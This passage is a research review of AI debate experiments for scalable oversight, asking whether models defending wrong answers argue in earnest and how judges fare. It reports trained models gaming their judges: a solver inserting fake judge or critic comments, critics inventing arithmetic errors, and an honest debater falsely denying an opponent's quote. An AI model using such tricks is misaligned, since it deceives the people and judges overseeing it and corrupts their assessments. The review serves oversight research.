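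Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strengths and found no strong relationship between their Elo ratings and judge accuracy, which Radhakrishnan thought probably reflected the models' limited abilities. Another possible explanation is that training removed concessions. Suppose a debater with the wrong answer initially concedes in 10% of debates, and the judge is right in all of those and in 70% of the rest. Accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 73%. If training eliminates the concessions and raises the judge's accuracy against a committed opponent from 70% to 73%, overall accuracy is still 73%, so the results don't show the improvement. Radhakrishnan doesn't report concessions, so readers can't check whether this happened.

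The update rates honest and dishonest debaters separately, which is more useful for studying weak dishonest play than an overall rating. Judge accuracy depended heavily on the difference between the two sides' ratings. A judge may therefore pick an answer simply because the debater defending it is more skilled, whether or not the answer is right. The judge at step 50 was less sensitive to this difference than earlier versions were.

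### Copying human debaters

Researchers can also train a model on examples of good debating instead of rewarding it for winning. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by the winning side in debates between people. The stories under debate were too long for the model, so the researchers cut them from about 7,000 tokens to 2,800, keeping the text around the quotes that the debaters had used. They tested the fine-tuned model on magazine articles, which were shorter than the stories.

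The fine-tuned model's Elo rating fell between those of the ordinary GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.0. Khan and colleagues found that it still couldn't produce compelling debates or follow complicated instructions. They didn't report its concession rate or its win rate when defending wrong answers. The experiment was also a poor test of the method, because the model was weak and the stories were truncated.

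Putting example transcripts in Claude 2.1's prompt helped even less. Eight transcripts raised its rating slightly, and 32 lowered it. Best-of-8 sampling worked much better than either.

### Self-play with Llama 3

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater using both example speeches and rewards for winning. They started with a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, modified to read much longer texts. They fine-tuned it on 564 speeches by human debaters and 2,010 by Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debater, which had chosen each speech from 32 drafts. They also included general instruction-following examples to preserve the model's other abilities.

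The next stage used a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. DPO makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting point. Arnesen and colleagues made the pairs as follows:

1. Two copies of the model debate a question for two turns. On each turn, one of them writes two alternative speeches.

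2. The debate continues separately from each alternative, which produces four complete transcripts.

3. The judge reads each transcript and gives a probability that the debater's answer is correct.

4. Each speech receives the average probability from the transcripts that contain it.

Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches have average probabilities *C*₀ and *C*₁, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

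1 / (1 + e^(−7(*C*₀ − *C*₁))).

Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so a speech for a wrong answer is compared only with another speech for that answer. If a concession leaves the judge with 5% confidence in the answer and a bluff leaves 30%, the formula sets the model's target probability of preferring the bluff at 85%. If the bluff raises confidence only to 10%, the target is 59%, so the model is under much less pressure to defend a hopeless answer. A reward based on log odds, like Radhakrishnan's, would have distinguished more sharply between a concession and a weak bluff. Arnesen and colleagues tried one, but the resulting model won only 42% of its debates against the model trained with the simpler reward.

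They ran this process twice, adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions each time, with an equal number of pairs for each answer.

### The judge and the three consultancies

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without this training, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right. A more sceptical judge makes consultancy a stronger baseline to compare debate against.

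Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant with the same method and tested it in three ways. In single consultancy, the judge reads a case for one answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads separate cases for the two answers, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant sees the other's. These were the accuracies on 433 hard QuALITY questions, averaged over versions of each model from different stages of training:

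| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate | 77% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Single consultancy | 68% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over single consultancy came from letting the judge compare two cases. Refutation seems to have contributed little, since debates with only one turn, where nobody can reply, were just as accurate as debates with two. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference, using models they had not trained to debate. This is a concern for using debate to defend against good liars, because the argument for debate relies on an opponent exposing the lie.

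Self-play training made the debater more persuasive. Its win rate against the other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and it won 82.5% of its contests against the version trained only on examples. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the same period (*p* < 10⁻⁶). The consultant also became more persuasive, and its win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but judge accuracy did not improve.

The models also learned different habits, with the debater quoting 96% more words from the story after self-play and the consultant quoting 70% fewer, though the consultant's change was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the different versions of the debater almost exactly as the trained judge had (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned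 tricks that worked mainly on the trained judge.

### Did the dishonest debater improve?

Arnesen and colleagues didn't count concessions or report a separate win rate for wrong answers. When a model debates itself, the dishonest side's win rate equals the judge's error rate, which averaged about 23% and fell by 4 percentage points during training. The dishonest side didn't necessarily get worse at lying, because its opponent was improving too.

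The overall win rates don't show whether training improved the model's arguments for wrong answers either. Each model argued for both answers, and it won the contest if the judge's average confidence in it was above 50%. Suppose that before self-play training, a model debating itself gets 70% confidence with the correct answer and 30% with the wrong one. If training raises the first figure to 85% and leaves the second unchanged, the trained model averages 57.5% against its earlier version and wins without having improved on wrong answers.

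One pair of published transcripts suggests that training may have had few concessions to remove. The debaters argued over whether a character wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever, and the story clearly supports the first answer. The original Llama model, assigned the second, insisted in both of its speeches that the character was ready for a permanent commitment, but quoted nothing from the story. After training, the dishonest debater also held its position, but supported it with real quotes, even presenting the character's line about needing a wife "for at least a year or two" as evidence of a lasting commitment.

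The honest debater behaved worse in one respect, claiming that its opponent's quote from the story didn't exist and then quoting the same sentence itself. Rewarding persuasion can therefore teach the debater with the right answer to make false claims too.

It is also unclear how often the dishonest debater knew that its answer was wrong. Before self-play, when Arnesen and colleagues let the model choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly only 66% of the time. The model may have believed the wrong answer on many of the remaining questions, and would then have had no reason to concede. Judge accuracy in debate was 82.5% on the questions the model got right and 65.7% on the others. Training improved accuracy on both groups, so the gain didn't come only from questions the model got right.

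### Training experiments in 2026

More recent experiments use stronger models but have moved away from assigning one side a wrong answer. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the solver and the critic were copies of a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged their work on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

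The researchers compared this with training a solver alone to convince the judge. The solver learned to mislead the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Rewarding the solver for persuasion made it good at defending wrong answers, even though nobody had told it to argue for them.

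With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, and the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The accuracy of the solver with a critic peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the lone solver and 77.3% for a solver rewarded for correct answers. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near the peak, while the lone solver's declined.

The critic's concessions became rare during training, but Kenton and colleagues give no rates for them. They also don't report how often the judge sided with the critic against a correct solution, which would be the closest equivalent to a dishonest debater's win rate. Their measure of the judge's performance combines this error with the opposite one, accepting a wrong solution.

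Debaters that conceded less did not always argue better. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. In training with a deliberately weakened judge, a critic told to mislead was vague at first and sometimes conceded. It became much better at deceiving the judge by learning to invent arithmetic errors, which the judge often believed.

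Training the critic to persuade the judge of the truth was harder. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether the critic had to defend a solution or attack it. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to identify correct solutions itself. The researchers suspect the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent to give useful feedback.

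Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, using a Qwen3 model. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) that used best-of-N as a substitute for training that needs less compute. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but choosing the critic's most persuasive drafts improved it little further. In their review of this work, Carro and colleagues call debate training promising but consider the exploitation of judges an unsolved problem.

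Researchers could test whether debate training improves dishonest play by adapting the comparison of models with and without honesty training. They would run versions from different stages of debate training against the same honest opponent, and record both concessions and wins with wrong answers. If most of the later version's extra wins came from debates the earlier version had conceded, training would have helped mainly by making the model less likely to concede when defending a wrong answer. Extra wins in the other debates would show that its arguments had also improved.

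## Human debaters, helpful-only models and sincerely mistaken models

Persuasion training usually starts from a model that has already learned to be honest, and such a model may argue poorly for an answer it has judged wrong. To avoid this problem, researchers can have the wrong answer defended by a person, a model without the usual honesty training, or a model that has misunderstood the question and believes the answer is right.

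### Students from a university debate team

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, with at least a year of competitive experience. Competitive debaters regularly defend positions they don't hold, so these students had less reason than a safety-trained model to stop defending a wrong answer.

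The researchers used only hard QuALITY questions that annotators thought needed more than one or two sentences of context, which made it harder for the honest debater to win with a single quote. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge and debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the platform showed the judge the speeches only when both were ready.

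A debater's score was log₂ *p*, where *p* was the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Raising *p* from 5% to 20% was worth two points, as much as raising it from 20% to 80%. Dishonest debaters also had their own leaderboard, so they competed against other people defending wrong answers. Both gave them a reason to keep trying in debates they expected to lose.

The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. The judges were human in every case:

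| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

When humans debated, debate's ten-point lead was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that judges could realistically reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Flawed questions may therefore account for nearly half of the judges' errors in human debates.

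When the human consultants defended a wrong answer, they fooled the judge 40% of the time, whereas dishonest debaters won only 16% of their debates. The experiment therefore included convincing deception for debate to overcome, which the coding pilots lacked.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. They also acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. This is hard to check because a researcher would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the opponent could have answered it.

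Some of the dishonest debaters' wins also resulted more from their opponents' mistakes than from their own skill. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition that the judge held. A debate could fall into both groups.

Using people does not guarantee a useful experiment either. In the 2022 single-turn experiment on QuALITY, people also wrote the arguments for wrong answers, but debate did not help the judges. Michael and colleagues point out that those judges could skim the passage for 90 seconds, so they may have paid little attention to the arguments. The writers also never had to defend their claims against an opponent. Human debaters are also slow, and this project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

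### Why debate didn't help with GPT-4

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate was no more accurate than consultancy. The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for debate's lead over consultancy runs from about −14.5 to +10.5 percentage points. The experiment therefore can't rule out a lead as large as the one with human debaters.

If the result is real, weak dishonesty explains part of it. The table shows how often judges were right about each kind of consultant. The 88% figure is an estimate from the overall accuracy, assuming that half of the human consultants defended each answer.

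| Consultant | Defending the correct answer | Defending the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% |

GPT-4 fooled judges in 13% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants. A difference this large would rarely happen by chance with samples of this size. If GPT-4 had lied as well as the humans and argued for correct answers no better or worse than it did, consultancy accuracy would have been 67% instead of 80%. Debate would then have been 11 points ahead if debate accuracy had stayed the same, but GPT-4 would probably also have become better at defending wrong answers in debates.

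But judge accuracy in GPT-4's debates was only 78%, six points lower than in the human debates, though the difference could be chance. Weak dishonesty cannot explain the lower accuracy, because a poor liar makes the judge's task easier and should have raised it. The likely reason is that GPT-4 also debated poorly when it had the correct answer.

GPT-4 debaters quoted an average of 127 new characters from the story per round, compared with 362 for human debaters. About 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans. Judges also gave GPT-4 a lower score for engaging with its opponent's arguments (1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for humans).

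GPT-4's weak dishonesty probably raised accuracy in consultancy, while its weak debating in general kept debate from being more accurate than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that RLHF may partly explain why GPT-4 lied poorly, but they also say they may not have worked hard enough on its prompt.

Khan and colleagues' later results suggest that the prompt and the model mattered a lot. With GPT-4-Turbo, more careful prompts and best-of-16 sampling, debate had the same ten-point lead over consultancy as with human debaters. Their published error rates imply that consultants with the wrong answer fooled human judges at least a third of the time. The judges and questions were different, but that rate is much closer to the human consultants' 40% than to GPT-4's 13%. At least on QuALITY, a safety-trained model can apparently be made to lie fairly well even with its honesty training intact.

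### What a helpful-only model might change

A helpful-only model hasn't been trained to refuse deceptive requests, so it should treat defending a wrong answer as an ordinary task. It differs from a base model, which has learned to predict text but doesn't reliably follow the rules of a debate, and from a model that has been trained to deceive.

Khan and colleagues expected helpful-only models to do better on MMLU's exam questions. The NYU coding team also had reason to want one, because it would presumably have accepted the instructions to mislead the judge that the team had to remove for Claude 3 Opus.

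*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also suggests repeating its experiments with helpful-only models, because RLHF had trained all of its debaters to be honest. Michael and colleagues worry that if developers start debate training only from models that are already helpful and honest, the dishonest side may never try some effective strategies. The honest side would then never learn to answer those strategies, and a more capable model might discover them later.

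These expectations are reasonable, but removing the reluctance may not be enough. Training for helpfulness also rewards accurate answers, because users usually want them, so a helpful-only model might be willing to lie but have little practice at it. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards was not significantly more persuasive than the standard version, although the standard version had rarely refused.

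Helpful-only models are also hard to access. AI developers hold most of them and have good reason not to release them, because a model that helps with any request would also help with fraud or weapons. University researchers would need a developer's permission to use one.

The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify to make it less likely to refuse. The NYU team thought Llama 3 70B might be good enough for their purpose, though preparing it would take a fair amount of work. However, a model that never refuses can still hedge or concede. The changes might also damage its reasoning, which would weaken it on both sides of a debate.

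No debate experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a helpful-only model, or one fine-tuned specifically to defend wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues came closest when they told a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. They started from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, but apparently not yet through RLHF. They call their prompts a relatively mild test and leave to future work the study of models that have learned to be misaligned.

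Early in training, the model made unexplained leaps in its working or ended with an answer that its own calculations did not support. If it really had not been through RLHF, RLHF can't be the only reason that models lie badly about mathematics. But supervised fine-tuning can also teach honesty, so its behaviour does not show what a helpful-only model would do.

Future experiments can compare their results with those of the human consultants. A helpful-only model that fooled human judges in about 40% of consultancies on these QuALITY questions would be lying about as well as the students did. If it fooled them in only 13%, as GPT-4 did, removing its honesty training would not have fixed the weak dishonest play.

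### Letting a model choose its answer

A model that sincerely believes a wrong answer has no reason to argue for it weakly. Researchers can study such cases by letting the model choose which answer to defend and looking at the questions where it chooses a wrong one.

In open debate, one debater, called the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers, as the consultant does in open consultancy, and its opponent has to defend the other one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared these protocols with the usual assigned ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. There were three kinds of task:

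| Task | How often the model chose the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Questions about a text that the judge cannot read | 88% |
| Questions without a text, including mathematics and logic | 84% |
| Questions with images | 71% |

These percentages make it hard to compare accuracy in open and assigned consultancy. On the second kind of task, a judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be right 84% of the time in open consultancy but only 50% of the time in assigned consultancy.

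When debaters and consultants were assigned answers to defend, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy on all three kinds of task. This advantage often disappeared in open consultancy, where the consultant chose which answer to defend. On questions about a hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other two kinds of task, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and the weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

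The results differ on questions where the model chose the wrong answer. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so they usually accepted its mistakes. In open debate, they rejected the protagonist's mistakes much more often, but also accepted its correct answers somewhat less often. The debates probably helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones, and did not just make them more sceptical of both, because the gain on wrong answers was larger than the loss on right ones.

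For this comparison, the researchers reused the existing debates with assigned answers. They labelled as the protagonist whichever debater had the answer that Gemini chose when asked directly, so the opponent always defended an answer that Gemini itself had rejected. If the protagonist was right, the opponent was, as usual, reluctantly lying, but if the protagonist was wrong, the opponent was defending the correct answer while believing it was false.

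Any reluctance to lie would therefore have weakened the honest side on the questions where the protagonist was mistaken. Open debate still did much better than open consultancy on those questions. This is one of the few results in favour of debate that reluctance to lie cannot explain.

The researchers also found that consultants who had chosen a wrong answer fooled judges more often than consultants who had been assigned one. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, models argued better for what they believed, so sincerity may have made these consultants more convincing. The researchers suggest instead that the questions Gemini got wrong were harder than average, so judges were also more likely to get them wrong. A fair test of whether sincerity matters would have a model that knew the right answers defend the same wrong ones.

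### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues left the critic free to agree with the proposer's solution, which removed the last assigned role. They compared this protocol with open consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from coloured grids.

Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for incorrect solutions, for example, combines the share of them that the judge finds with the share of the judge's "incorrect" labels that are right. Macro-F1 penalises a judge who accepts everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%.

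The table gives debate's lead over consultancy in percentage points. The accuracy figures come from a later account of the experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Debater and judge | Task | Lead in macro-F1 | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +10.8 |
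| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | +0.6 |

The first three gains in macro-F1 were statistically significant and the last two results were not. The first figure depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler one, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points.

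A reader commenting on the later account objected that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly, because consultancy judges accept more solutions and the measure penalises this even when both judges are guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect would give debate a lead of only about one point for the first pair of models. Accuracy also rose in the three successful pairings, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

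Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The two judges that debate didn't help did less of their own checking when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the solution itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates.

Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems, where debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs of models. For one of those two pairs, the gpt-oss models, the judge's macro-F1 was 74.6% in debate and 68.2% in consultancy, but 75.0% when the judge saw only the proposer's solution, without further argument. So debate did not help the judge. It beat consultancy because the consultant's defence of its own solution lowered the judge's score, which can happen even if the consultant does not mean to mislead.

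The judges were much less reliable when the critic was mistaken. For the first Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. For the gpt-oss pair, recall fell from 90.3% to 56.4%. Critics tend to make mistakes on harder problems, which probably explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably just approving the critic's opinion, even though the prompt told them to check the solution themselves.

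Their earlier finding that successful judges nearly always checked was based only on verdicts that turned out to be correct. A judge could check carefully in those cases and still copy the critic's mistakes in others, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

A mistaken model argues without reluctance, but unlike a liar that knows the correct answer, it can't tell which evidence to hide and may include the line of working that reveals its error. It also defends whatever wrong answer it reached, whereas a liar can choose the falsehood that is easiest to make convincing.

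When one copy of a model lies, the other copy usually knows the right answer and can try to expose the lie, but when the model is sincerely mistaken, its opponent probably shares the mistake. If the opponent can choose its side, it may agree, leaving nobody to argue for the right answer. Debate could therefore work against lies but fail against sincere mistakes, or the reverse.

The reader who questioned macro-F1 also objected that a protocol in which the critic can agree with the proposer looks like an elaborate way of grading answers, and that research on scalable oversight needs to test debaters who are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their protocol is not adversarial. They chose it partly because assigning answers makes consultancy look artificially bad, and they plan to train models with both kinds of debate.

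Honest mistakes also become rarer as models improve. A model that answers 84% of questions correctly gets only about 20 wrong in a set of 128, which is already a small sample. A better model would make fewer mistakes, and on increasingly unusual questions.

Researchers could test directly whether deliberate liars win more debates than sincerely mistaken debaters. They would collect wrong answers that one model sincerely defends, then ask a skilled person or a helpful-only model to defend the same answers after learning the correct ones. The opponent and the judge would stay the same. If the informed debater won more often, experiments with honest mistakes would underestimate how well a deliberate liar can do.

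## Whether debate still helps when the wrong side is argued well

There are two reasonable predictions about what will happen when dishonest debaters try hard to win. The first, the skill prediction, is that judges will stay accurate as both debaters improve, because the honest side gains more from skill. An honest debater can use skill to find the evidence that settles a question, but a liar can only use it to distract the judge from that evidence. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges, and judge accuracy also rose during Arnesen and colleagues' self-play training.

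The reluctance prediction is that current results depend on dishonest debaters not trying to win. If they did try, judge accuracy would fall towards the level the judge could reach without a debate. The tournament and the self-play experiment can't rule this out, because neither reported how often debaters conceded.

Both predictions could be correct, since commitment and skill differ. Suppose a debater's Elo rating is 200 points higher when it argues for correct answers than for incorrect ones, which predicts a judge accuracy of 76%. If the debater stops holding back when it lies, its rating for incorrect answers might rise by 100 points, lowering accuracy to 64%. If further training then added 150 points to the honest side's rating and 100 to the dishonest side's, accuracy would rise to 70%.

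### A forceful lie against a neutral truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) used five small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each debate, one copy of a model explained the true answer to a question, another defended a false answer, and a third was the judge. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset whose wrong answers resemble common misconceptions. One question was whether sharks can get cancer. They can, but the dishonest debater answered that sharks have a unique immune system.

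The dishonest debater was prompted to be forceful and emotional, and not to express doubt or mention opposing evidence. The honest debater had to stay objective and avoid persuasion. Each wrote one answer, with a limit of between 30 and 300 words, and neither could reply to the other.

Agarwal and Khanna wanted to count confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones. If *c*ᵢ is the judge's confidence on question *i*, their measure is

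(sum of *c*ᵢ over the questions the judge gets wrong) / (sum of *c*ᵢ over all questions).

Agarwal and Khanna's main analyses weight the dishonest debater's win rate by the judge's confidence, so their results are hard to compare with win rates from other experiments. If a judge gets three questions out of ten wrong, with a confidence of 0.9 on those three and 0.6 on the rest, the win rate is 30%, but the weighted rate is 2.7/6.9, or 39%. Agarwal and Khanna found that even the smaller models could make the judge confidently wrong. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words.

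The dishonest debater was at least nominally committed to its side here, but the honest debater was instructed not to compete. The experiment also included no test of how the judge would answer without reading any arguments. Small models probably repeat some of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so a judge that sided with the dishonest debater might have chosen the false answer anyway.

The single round favours the liar too, because a statement that gets no reply only has to sound plausible. In the two-move game that Irving and colleagues described, it has to survive the best possible reply. An honest debater with a second turn could have cited documented tumours in sharks, for example. A poor result in a one-round format is therefore weak evidence about whether debate can expose a committed liar.

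### A judge who can check a few facts

A small experiment with Llama 3.3 70B had a fairer format. Two copies of the model debated questions about invented worlds for three rounds, and both could read a page-long description of the world. The judge couldn't read it, but could put a limited number of yes-or-no questions about it to another copy of the model. There were 106 debate questions and three debates on each, which makes 318 debates per condition. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

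| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% (39 debates) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse when they could ask a fact-checker a few questions. The researcher read the debates that a judge had got right without questions but wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the fact-checker had cast doubt on a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it, and the fact-checker answered no.

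The smaller judge made a different mistake in about 80% of its cases. It confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then treated this as a reason to believe the whole argument. A tool that verifies quotations exactly, like Khan and colleagues', would prevent the fact-checker's errors but not this one.

The judge's 1.9% error rate is harder to explain. The judge had no prior information about these worlds and no way to check anything, yet it was right in 312 of 318 debates. The answers themselves may have revealed which one was correct. In the published example, the correct answer contains precise figures and the wrong one doesn't. This explanation is a guess, because nobody tested a judge that saw only the question and the two answers.

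The dishonest debater may also have been too honest about its opponent's evidence. In the published example, the question is whether a blockade strengthened a country's economy. The honest debater said that the country's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output and that its rival had lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater accepted both facts but called the first "misleading" and the second a "temporary setback". It never conceded the question, but it confirmed its opponent's evidence to a judge who had no other way of knowing the evidence was true.

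A bolder liar would have denied the figures, and the honest debater could not have proved them without an evidence tool, so the lack of such tools favours a committed liar. The experiment may also have understated the value of fact-checking. If the liar rarely says anything false about the text, the judge's questions can expose few lies, and their main effect is the harm from misunderstood answers. One example can't show how often this happened, but it is a good reason not to treat the liar's low win rates as strong evidence for debate.

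### Two equally good cases

The dishonest side did much better in the detective stories used by Liu and colleagues. Their main result was about manipulation, but 72 of their 369 participants judged debates without any. These participants picked the debater accusing the real culprit 51% of the time, so the dishonest side won about 49% of the time, compared with 16% in the student debates run by Michael and colleagues.

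Weak dishonest play was unlikely in these debates because the researchers planned both cases in advance. They prepared two incriminating and two exculpatory reasons for each suspect, and a model then graded the finished debates. If either side argued a debate badly, the researchers regenerated it until both sides passed.

This procedure probably also removed part of the truth's advantage. There is usually more evidence against a guilty suspect than against an innocent one, but here both sides had the same number of reasons. The experiment therefore tests whether people can tell a true case from a false one of similar quality, while the skill prediction is that the two cases will differ in quality when both debaters are free to do their best. The 51% also lacks a baseline. The innocent suspects were the ones readers had most often thought guilty, so people who saw no debate might have scored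 below 50%.

Another limitation of the manipulated debates is that Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged. If one side's new speech contained a logical fallacy, the other side's rebuttal still answered the old speech. An opponent who could respond to the manipulation might have helped, since participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

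Judges were also much more accurate when the honest side spoke first. In the debates without manipulation, they were right 75% of the time when it spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each story had the same speaking order in every debate. The honest side spoke second in the two stories where judges did worst, so the difference may come from the stories rather than the order.

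One of the easier stories was about a stolen necklace, and the debate contained a physical clue to the culprit. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of the others had noticed that an innocent colonel's suit had large pockets. So an honest debater can present the decisive evidence and still lose if the judge finds something else more interesting.

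### Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides

Carro and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests with human judges. They generated 200 debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, giving each side three turns of up to 100 words. The dishonest copy probably tried in earnest to win, because the rules forbade it to concede and the same model had been persuasive as a consultant.

The human judges first said which of two statements they believed, then read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). These percentages imply 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. But other participants read the same kind of debate, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before they discussed it in a group. Across all participants, judges were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so the dishonest side won about 39% of the time.

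Debate therefore helped people only a little when the dishonest debater argued in earnest. Its advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. Consultancy judges finished nearly nine points lower than the 92 debate judges, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in samples this small. The debate judges had also started about ten points lower, which left them more room to improve.

The judges' confidence was informative about their accuracy. Those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as feedback, although a dishonest debater with enough practice might learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

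Model judges had mixed results. These are their accuracies when the researchers did not give them a belief about the topic beforehand:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could add little and might mislead them. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, answered correctly fairly often before the debate but did no better than chance afterwards. The two debaters' arguments apparently swayed it about equally, which cancelled out its prior knowledge.

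The debates had no evidence tool, which again favours the liar. When two copies of Claude contradict each other about a fusion experiment, a person without access to sources can only compare how believable they sound. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. A debater can do this far more easily if it can prove the information is genuine.

### The four tests compared

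| Test | Number of debates | Dishonest side's win rate | Was the dishonest side committed? | Was the honest side equally strong? | Prediction supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Khanna | Five models, ten length limits each | Confidence-weighted rates | Yes, by instruction | No, it was told not to persuade | Neither |
| Fact-checking with Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 318 per condition (39 with 20 questions) | 0% to 9% | Doubtful | Yes | Skill, weakly |
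| Liu and colleagues, without manipulation | 4, judged by 72 people | About 49% | Yes | Yes, by design | Reluctance, weakly |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 200 | About 39% | Probably | Yes | Both in part |

These results don't include concession rates, so the entries about commitment rest on the instructions and a few examples. The dishonest side won most often in the tests that did most to make it argue well, which fits the reluctance prediction. But those tests also used human judges who had no way to check a claim, and either difference could explain the higher win rates. The result for human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues partly supports each prediction, because debate still helped, but the judges were wrong far more often than in Khan and colleagues' debates, where the error rate was 12%.

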